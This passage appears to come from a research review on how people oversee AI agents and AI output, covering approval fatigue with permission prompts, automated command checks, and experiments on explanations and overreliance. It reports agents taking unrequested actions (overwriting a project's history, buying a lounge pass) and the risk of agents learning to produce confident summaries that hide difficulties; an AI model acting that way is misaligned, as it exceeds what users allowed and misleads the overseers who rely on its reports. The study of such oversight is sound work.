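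Counting clicks or tests would be a poor way to tell whether an operator is paying attention. Participants who fixed a defect spent a larger share of the task without typing than those who did not (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. They also took longer (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but that includes time spent repairing the code after finding the problem. Programming skill seemed to matter too. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

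After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks were specific to the task, and they more often recognized what the results meant, though they were no more likely to make extra checks. The feedback may have taught them that passing tests wasn't enough, or they may have improved with practice.

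A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

A programmer may see dozens of permission prompts in a day, nearly all of them for harmless commands. Many people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic has measured it in Claude Code, its coding agent, which used to require the user's approval before running most commands. In the newer "auto mode", a second AI model reviews commands in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

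Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

| | Dangerous commands stopped |
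|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Automated check | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| Stopped by the check but approved by the tester | 800 |
| Stopped by the tester but allowed by the check | 6 |

The testers added very little to the check, stopping six of the 116 commands it allowed. If either a tester or the check could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

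Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can explain only part of the failure.

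The sample is large enough that the 13.6% figure is unlikely to be off by more than about two percentage points for testers like these. The figure for ordinary work is less certain. The testers may have been careless because they weren't risking their own code, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default.

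More seriously, Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, or how often the automated check would have blocked those same commands. Without these rates, the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from distinguishing safe commands from unsafe ones more accurately and how much from being more willing to block commands. It also didn't measure how safe the prompts made testers feel, so it provides evidence about catching errors but not about trust.

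Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, does report both kinds of error for the check. A quick first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Adding a second stage, in which the model reasons about whatever the first stage flagged, cut wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The rates for harmless actions come from 10,000 actions in real work at the company, but the miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the true two-stage miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

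Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came from real use, but people chose their own mode, possibly according to the task. An AI model graded the sessions, and the figures cover only flagged ones, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary work.

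### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. The 3% alone doesn't prove that people are inattentive, because if only one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect operator will refuse just 1%. The experiment gives better evidence, because every tester had a command they should have refused.

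The 39% isn't a catch rate either, because people may reject a plan when they have changed their minds or want a different approach, and asking for changes is easy before the work has started. But operators can also compare a plan's description of the task with what they asked for, whereas judging a command may require technical knowledge and a guess about its effects. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

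An experiment with plain-language prompts suggests that the wording and frequency of prompts may matter a great deal. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight routine actions and left the other ten to the participants. A third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

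| | Every action | AI review first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

In Yan's study, people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of those the task needed, so they could evidently tell the two apart. Their catch rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers, but Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language and the session was short. More than a third of the actions were also unrequested, which gave people a reason to keep reading the prompts.

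The two experiments also define a mistake differently. Of the people who saw every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. That counted as overreach because nobody had asked for the call, but some participants may have found it useful.

Setting rules in advance reduced the number of prompts but also reduced protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. They may have approved more because they thought their rules had already dealt with the risks, though Yan didn't test this. Some of the rules group also joined later and weren't randomly assigned.

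Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, even though those who set their own rules let the most unrequested actions through.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Approval fatigue may be part of a larger problem. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that, because of how companies design agents, the work of overseeing them wears down the abilities it requires.

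The person who supervises an agent is usually also the person who wants the task finished, so each request for approval interrupts their own work. The agent works too fast for the operator to check every decision, as Bainbridge observed of earlier automation. Most of those decisions are routine, which encourages quick, habitual judgments, and people don't easily switch to careful thought when something unusual comes up. Over time, operators who leave the work to the agent get less practice at it and lose the skill to recognize a mistake.

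Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop if developers count approvals as success and train agents on them. Tired operators may then reward output that is easy to approve, such as a confident summary that leaves out the difficulties.

The decline in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about routine approvals, and Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews support the claim that developers feel distant from code they didn't write. There is less evidence that months of supervising agents make people worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues argue from earlier research, much of it on other forms of automation or on chatbots, and report no experiment with operators of agents. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects. But the study had 36 participants, who described their own experience, so it could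 have missed a moderate loss of skill.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as the work unfolds. There are some signs of adaptation, though. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users more often let the agent act without asking, but also interrupted it more often. These users may have shifted their attention from single commands to the direction of the work.

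Mitchell and colleagues agree that better displays would help, but doubt that a better log can do much for someone who has been approving actions for hours. They also want employers to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and stop rewarding sheer output.

### Leaving routine approvals to an automated check

Anthropic's answer is to have an automated check, rather than a person, review most actions. The check isn't subject to fatigue, and the realistic alternative is often no review at all. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

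Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for properties that don't require judgment. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the review these checks can take over, and what the operator should do with the attention they free up.

Suppose a team's agent runs 2,000 commands a week, ten of them dangerous. People who stop 13.6% of dangerous commands would catch one or two. An automated check that stops 89% would catch about nine. If it also flagged 0.4% of the harmless commands, it would raise about eight false alarms. The team could then review about 17 commands instead of 2,000, and about half of them would be dangerous instead of one in 200. The two rates come from separate tests, so the real numbers could be quite different.

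People might not judge those 17 commands any better. In Yan's experiment, the AI review cut the number of prompts from 18 to ten, and seven of those ten were for unrequested actions. Participants still blocked slightly fewer of those actions than people who saw all 18 prompts. But 18 prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the result may not hold for someone who would otherwise see hundreds.

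The team would also never look at the dangerous command that the check missed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. The check has to infer what the user meant by "clean up", which the user already knows.

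Anthropic acknowledges that its auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. A team could follow that advice by keeping a short list of actions that a person must always review, such as deleting customer data or changing a live system. The prompt for each could describe the action's effect next to the user's original request, so that the operator can see whether the user asked for it.

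## What helps people reject wrong AI output

The displays that have most clearly helped people reject wrong AI output give them something to check it against. Most explanations and confidence scores don't provide such a check, and their average benefit across experiments is small. A permission prompt can provide one by showing an action's effect next to the user's original request, so the operator can compare the two.

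### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one estimate. Because experiments measure performance in different ways, researchers convert each result into a standardized effect. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a gain of five percentage points.

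*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

| People with AI help, compared with | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
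| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

One study in the analysis used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so for every 100 reviews, they changed four more right AI answers to wrong ones than they corrected. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so for every 100 pictures, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors (63%). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

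They also tested whether people did better when the interface showed an explanation or a confidence score. Neither made a significant difference. But the test compared experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; "XAI" means explainable AI) draws on 27 articles for a more direct comparison, between people who saw AI advice with an explanation and people in the same experiment who saw only the advice. Among 7,706 participants, explanations had an average effect of 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who saw explanations would outscore a random person who didn't about 52.5% of the time.

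Even the overall average effect may be too high. Haag graded each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded many participants afterward. The average effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average was 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag looked only at feature scores, similar cases and counterfactuals (what change to the input would have changed the AI's answer), so the results offer little evidence about written rationales.

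Both meta-analyses measure overall performance, which can rise while the catch rate falls, as happened with the bank's interface B. Their averages also mix tasks where an explanation lets people check the answer with tasks where it doesn't.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is often a choice about effort. People can solve the problem themselves, check the AI's answer, or save the effort and accept it. In its simplest form, the idea is that checking is worthwhile if

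chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking fixes the error × value of fixing it > cost of checking

Suppose one loan recommendation in ten is wrong, checking the payslips fixes 70% of the wrong ones, and each fix is worth $200. Checking is then worth $14 per application, which pays for 20 minutes of work by an officer who costs the bank $42 an hour. But the officer does the work and the bank gets most of the benefit, so the officer may spend much less than 20 minutes checking. An explanation encourages checking if it makes the check quicker or more likely to find the error. A rationale that takes as long to verify as the application itself doesn't help in either way.

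Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit about 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the exit it named, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

The drawn route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in small mazes, which they could easily solve themselves, and no clear difference in medium mazes. In the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. If the paper's estimate is in log-odds, as its size suggests, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were almost six times as high without the route.

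Some participants got the same kind of route in words ("left, up, right") instead of as a drawing. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation, because tracing each written step through the maze took more effort than following the drawing.

The researchers then made the errors more obvious by coloring the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but they saw only about 45 wrong answers in total, so the true acceptance rate could still be several percent. A practical objection is that software able to detect a route crossing a wall could reject the answer without a person's help.

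Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each maze they got right. The AI was wrong in about a quarter of those mazes, so checking its answers perfectly was worth an average of about 12 cents per maze at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower one. Paying people for correct answers has not worked as well in more realistic tasks, perhaps because people who want to check an answer still need a practical way to do it.

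Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reached a similar conclusion from published experiments. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They compare the mazes to the classic computer science problem of deciding whether three colors are enough to color every point in a network so that no two linked points match. Finding such a coloring can take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each link once.

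Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. In the remaining three, people working with the AI did better than either alone even without an explanation, so it was unclear whether the explanation had helped.

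The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five successes, and Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were known. In one of the five, by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people answered difficult questions with the help of a language model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. The success may instead have come from participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which would not have required them to verify anything.

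Most decisions are also harder to verify than the solution to a maze. A loan officer can't check today whether an applicant will repay in five years, but can still compare the income figure in the AI's explanation with the applicant's payslips.

### Evidence without the AI's verdict

An interface can also show what the AI found without showing what it concluded. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Participants judged whether each sentence was accurate. They could search the web, and some also had an AI fact-checker that ran its own searches, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. A program confirmed that each quotation matched the search results word for word.

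Across all the sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident and was right only 60.5% of the time. They recruited ten groups of about 70 people and varied which parts of the AI's output each group saw.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
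|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The figure of about 45% follows from the paper's other averages. People who saw the reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. They seem to have become more willing to accept its verdict without getting better at judging it. With quotations alone, people gained eight points when the AI was right and 2.5 points when it was wrong. The 2.5-point gain could easily be due to chance, so the experiment shows that quotations avoided harm when the AI was wrong, but not that they helped people catch more errors.

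People who saw the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also did significantly worse when the AI was wrong. Search results without selected quotations made no difference, so the AI's selection of relevant passages seems to have mattered. People who saw only quotations still had to reach a verdict themselves, so if the AI had misread a relevant passage, they could use it without repeating the mistake.

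Jain and colleagues got the best results by letting the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and giving the rest to people with the quotations. When several people's judgments on each of those remaining sentences were combined, accuracy across the whole set was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people judged them without help and 87.7% for the AI alone. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. Some of the people with quotations had also taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the two-point difference.

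Offering people a bonus equal to their hourly rate for scoring at least 80% did not reduce overreliance. On the sentences the AI got wrong, people working without AI help scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it. But people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided people offered the same bonus.

### Seeing more than one answer

Another approach is to show people the case for a different answer, so that they don't consider only the one the AI prefers. Recchia and colleagues tried this with 192 people, who each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Before getting help, participants were right only 55% of the time. They then questioned a chatbot, GPT-3.5, which had correctly answered three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants first read the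 chatbot's arguments for both possible answers.

Talking to the chatbot made people more likely to believe the answer it had given the researchers. It multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about five, but by only about three among those who had read both arguments. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the chatbot had got wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss on the ones it had got right. Overall accuracy was 73% with both arguments and 69% without them, compared with 75% for the chatbot. Reading both arguments gave no significant advantage in the planned test.

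Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer after the chatbot had first given the wrong one. In 20 of them, the chatbot switched to supporting the right answer, so the person didn't need to override it. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from what the chatbot told them, or did both. Looking for contradictions may work less well with newer models that contradict themselves less.

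The debate format in Jain and colleagues' experiment was less promising. People saw two full sets of output arguing for opposite verdicts and were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than people without help (67.3%). They didn't over-rely on the AI, but the format didn't help them when the AI was right. It contained twice as much text as any other version, and many people may have ignored it.

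Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The questions were those on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, drawn from tests of knowledge, reading, fact-checking and deception detection. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right (p = .006) and 5.3 points on those it got wrong (p = .213).

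The researchers describe this difference as evidence of overreliance. But people's accuracy when the AI was wrong did not fall, whereas it did fall when Jain and colleagues showed a verdict with reasoning. Two suggestions may help more when the first is right. When the first was wrong, the second could still be right, but participants tended to fixate on the first and discount the second. The result is therefore better evidence that people accepted good suggestions than that they learned to reject bad ones.

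Xu, Dahmani and colleagues also tried dividing each question into smaller parts and asking people mainly about the parts where the AI was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on fact-finding questions, but lowered it by 41.7 points on difficult science questions. Each figure comes from about 30 questions or fewer, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

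Dividing up the task did not help with questions about deception. Participants had to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation, but the model broke this task into questions about the conversation's topic. If the conversation was about gardening, for example, participants got questions about gardening advice, and they could answer all of them correctly without considering whether the AI was being deceptive.

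### Research after reading the AI's answer

Searching the web to check an AI's answer can strengthen a mistaken belief. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

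Participants with the list of suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Either group would have scored 75% by accepting every answer. The list may have failed because its suggestions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Confidence in wrong answers rose even in a later group that earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they got right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. Someone who confirms several facts in an answer may become more confident in its conclusion, even if the mistake is in a step they haven't checked.

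People can reasonably trust an answer somewhat more after confirming part of it, so the rise in confidence doesn't by itself prove bias. The study also didn't randomly assign anyone to research without seeing the AI's answer. A separate group of ten people did work this way and averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored 58.3% and 50%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held anyone back, but the result is a good reason to test this properly.

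In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, quotations helped people who had not seen the AI's verdict, whereas Recchia and colleagues' participants began their research with the AI's conclusion in mind. That could explain the different results, but so could the difference in questions. A single web page can often show whether a sentence about vitamin C is accurate, while a question about contract law may require several sources and some legal training to interpret them.

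### Making people think first

An interface can also make people think before they accept the AI's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first or making them wait before they see an explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such measures, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone.

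Participants did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. These designs helped people with a high "need for cognition" (those who enjoy effortful thinking) more than others, so the designs may be least helpful to people already inclined to accept an answer without much thought.

Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that cognitive forcing also made people follow the AI less when it was right. Much of the effect may therefore come from people doubting all of the AI's output more, with little improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones. This extra doubt can still be worthwhile for an irreversible action, where an unnecessary refusal does less harm than a missed error.

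Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment chose a drug before seeing any advice, and wrong advice still led many of them to abandon the correct one. Answering first makes people think about the case, but it doesn't give them a new way to check the AI's reply.

### Links to the underlying calculation

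An interface can show people where an AI's number came from. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built such a display for a chatbot that analyzes visits to shopping websites. If the chatbot reports that 31.3% of visitors abandoned their carts, a user can point at the number to see which visitors the chatbot counted and how it calculated the figure. Here, 67.3% of mobile visitors from South Africa added something to a cart and 36% went on to the checkout, a difference of 31.3 points.

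In the second experiment, 90 people rated the accuracy of ten statements about the data on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong. One group saw only the statements, another also saw the code and its results, and a third saw the display with links.

| Average rating | Statements only | Code and results | Links to the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
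| Correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw the links distinguished correct from incorrect statements very well, but the display had already marked the errors in red. The researchers had chosen the errors themselves, so every mark was correct. A real system would need a second AI to find the errors and would sometimes mark the wrong claims. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to accurate warnings, but not how well they would do with unmarked links.

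The code is a fairer test because nothing in it was marked. People who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the right ones. With the code and its results, they rated the right ones 2.4 points higher, although about half of this group had little or no programming experience. Some errors were easy to spot without understanding the code, such as a statement that the United States had over 2,000 times as many visits as Colombia, when the correct figure was 1,844.

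Participants rated statements rather than accepting or rejecting them, so the experiment didn't measure how often people reject wrong output. Law and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which links to web sources made people rely more on a language model's correct answers and less on its wrong ones. The effect was stronger when the interface highlighted inconsistencies.

Marking output as verified can also backfire. This may have happened with the requirements lists for AI agents, where the green check marks were based on the agent's own account of its work. A mark is useful only if the check behind it can detect errors the AI missed.

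### Practice and feedback

People can also get better at the task itself. In the last round of Jain and colleagues' study, people from the same pool had more fact-checking experience, and their accuracy without AI help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer gave them a significant advantage. Showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them significantly less accurate than people who worked alone.

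Some of the improvement may have come from taking longer. People in the first round judged about 25 sentences an hour, while those in the last round averaged 13. The rounds also took place at different times. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to get more practice, so those who kept coming back may have been the most capable or motivated.

The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also fixed more silent defects after they saw how their earlier solutions had performed, although practice could partly explain that improvement too. Operators in ordinary work often get no such feedback. A loan officer may not learn for years whether a borrower repaid, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have. The bank could provide faster feedback by having someone recheck a sample of decisions against the documents and tell the officer within a few days about any errors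 they missed.

### Time spent per error caught

In the more successful experiments, people could compare the output with something that didn't depend on the AI's judgment, such as a wall in a maze, a passage on a web page or the result of a calculation. The comparison still took time. Jain and colleagues' participants averaged about four minutes per sentence in the round that compared the different displays. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study spent about 20 minutes per question, or 16 hours each, and did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

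The bank can estimate what such checks would cost. In the earlier example, putting payslips next to the AI's income figure raised the number of errors caught from 50 to 70 in 1,000 cases. The cost of catching those 20 extra errors depends on how long the officer spends on each case.

| Extra time per case | Total for 1,000 cases | Time per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 8 hours 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
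| 4 minutes | 67 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 16 hours 40 minutes |

If the AI improved to ten errors per 1,000 cases, the same check would catch two extra errors instead of 20, and each would take ten times as long to find. At half a minute per check, finding each extra error would take more than four hours, which may still be worthwhile if the error would have lost the bank a large loan.

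The bank could save time by checking only the cases where the AI is least confident, but this works only if the AI is unsure when it is wrong. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' experiment, the AI's confidence on questions about deception was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The officers would also have to do better than the AI on the doubtful cases. Across all the tests in this comparison, unaided people correctly answered fewer than three in ten of the questions that the AI got wrong.

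## Measuring an interface by the interventions it enables

To find out whether showing payslips beside the AI's income figure is worth an officer's time, a bank has to count the errors officers catch with and without the payslips. It could more easily measure how much officers trust the AI, which screen they prefer, how often they agree with its recommendations, or how many of their final decisions are right. But any of these measures can favor the interface with which officers catch fewer errors.

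### Ratings and practice tasks that mislead

Trust ratings carry some information about behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust in an AI also followed its advice more often, and trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. But agreement includes following the AI when it is wrong. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence also tended to report less trust, so a team that picks the display with the highest trust rating may get the one whose users check the evidence least.

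In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether ratings and proxy tasks predict performance on real decisions. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given percentage, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgments by showing either photos of four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

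In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would answer. Researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision the AI is meant to support. In another experiment, 65 people saw the AI's answer with an explanation and made the decision themselves. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
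|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Real decision: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real decision: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real decision: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decision: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People making real decisions trusted and preferred the list of ingredients, although it led them to miss more of the AI's errors. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations. Scores on the proxy task did not reflect the difference in missed errors either, since people predicted the AI's answer correctly 64% of the time with both explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

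The researchers suggest that a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone with a decision to make can ignore it. Asking people to think aloud, a common way of testing software, may have a similar effect. When 11 people thought aloud while making the real decisions, eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Talking through each decision may have made them think harder than usual.

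A measure of "appropriate reliance" that pools right and wrong advice can rise even when people catch no more errors. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, adding explanations raised this measure by 2.1 percentage points with one type of display and 3.8 with another. The catch rate was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The measure rose because people accepted more of the correct advice.

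### Catch rate, wrongful overrides and d-prime

A fair test needs the catch rate and at least one other figure:

wrongful-override rate = correct outputs overridden ÷ all correct outputs

A catch rate means little by itself, because an operator who rejects everything catches every error. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. Together the models caught at least 99% of the errors, however detailed the trace shown with each recommendation was. But as the trace grew more detailed, one model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. People may respond to traces differently, but a test of people that reported only catches would also fail to show how often they rejected correct recommendations.

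Signal detection theory, which researchers first developed for tasks such as watching a radar screen, combines the two rates into a measure of discrimination called d-prime:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful-override rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(10%) is −1.28 and z(90%) is 1.28. An operator who overrides right and wrong output equally often has a d′ of zero. A companion measure, the criterion c, shows where the acceptance threshold lies:

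c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(wrongful-override rate)]

A higher c means that the operator needs more doubt before overriding. Applied to the bank's interfaces, the formulas give these results.

| | Interface A | Interface B | A with payslips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 50% | 27% | 70% |
| Wrongful-override rate | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.81 |
| c | 0.64 | 1.25 | 0.38 |

For A, d′ is 0 − (−1.28), or 1.28. For B, it is −0.61 − (−1.88), or 1.27. The small difference comes from rounding the catch rate to a whole number of errors. B therefore only moved the threshold, while the payslips improved discrimination. By the same formula, the average rates in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment give a d′ of about 1.10 for the similar plates and 0.83 for the ingredients, which people trusted more.

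These formulas assume that operators' doubts about right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true. They also can't be used when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the number of overrides and one case to the total, so ten overrides out of ten count as 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used both measures to compare ways of presenting an AI's help. Its 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, and the AI was right 70% of the time. Recommendations made people more willing to say that the theme was present, lowering c by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no AI, but did not significantly change d′ or accuracy. Letting people explore the evidence without a recommendation barely changed c, and decisions took 48.5 seconds each, compared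 with 28.9 for a recommendation alone.

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but the lower threshold may have suited the task better, because people without AI help were reluctant to say that a theme was present. The experiment also counted themes found rather than AI errors caught. It shows that a recommendation can move a threshold without changing accuracy, but not that the new threshold is worse, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

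### The cost of each kind of mistake

Let M be the cost of a missed error and W the cost of a wrongful override. For 1,000 cases:

cost of A = 50M + 90W

cost of B = 73M + 27W

A lets through 23 fewer errors but leads to 63 more wrongful overrides, so it does less harm overall if a missed error is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a wrongful override.

Suppose a wrongful override costs the bank $200 in staff time and lost business. If a missed error costs $400, the mistakes made with A cost $38,000 and those made with B cost $34,600. If a missed error costs $1,000, the totals are $68,000 for A and $78,400 for B. Overall accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, so it favors B regardless of what each kind costs the bank.

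A with payslips has a total loss of 30M + 90W, which is always lower than the loss for A alone. It is also lower than the loss for B when a missed error is more than about 1.5 times as harmful as a wrongful override, not counting the officers' extra time.

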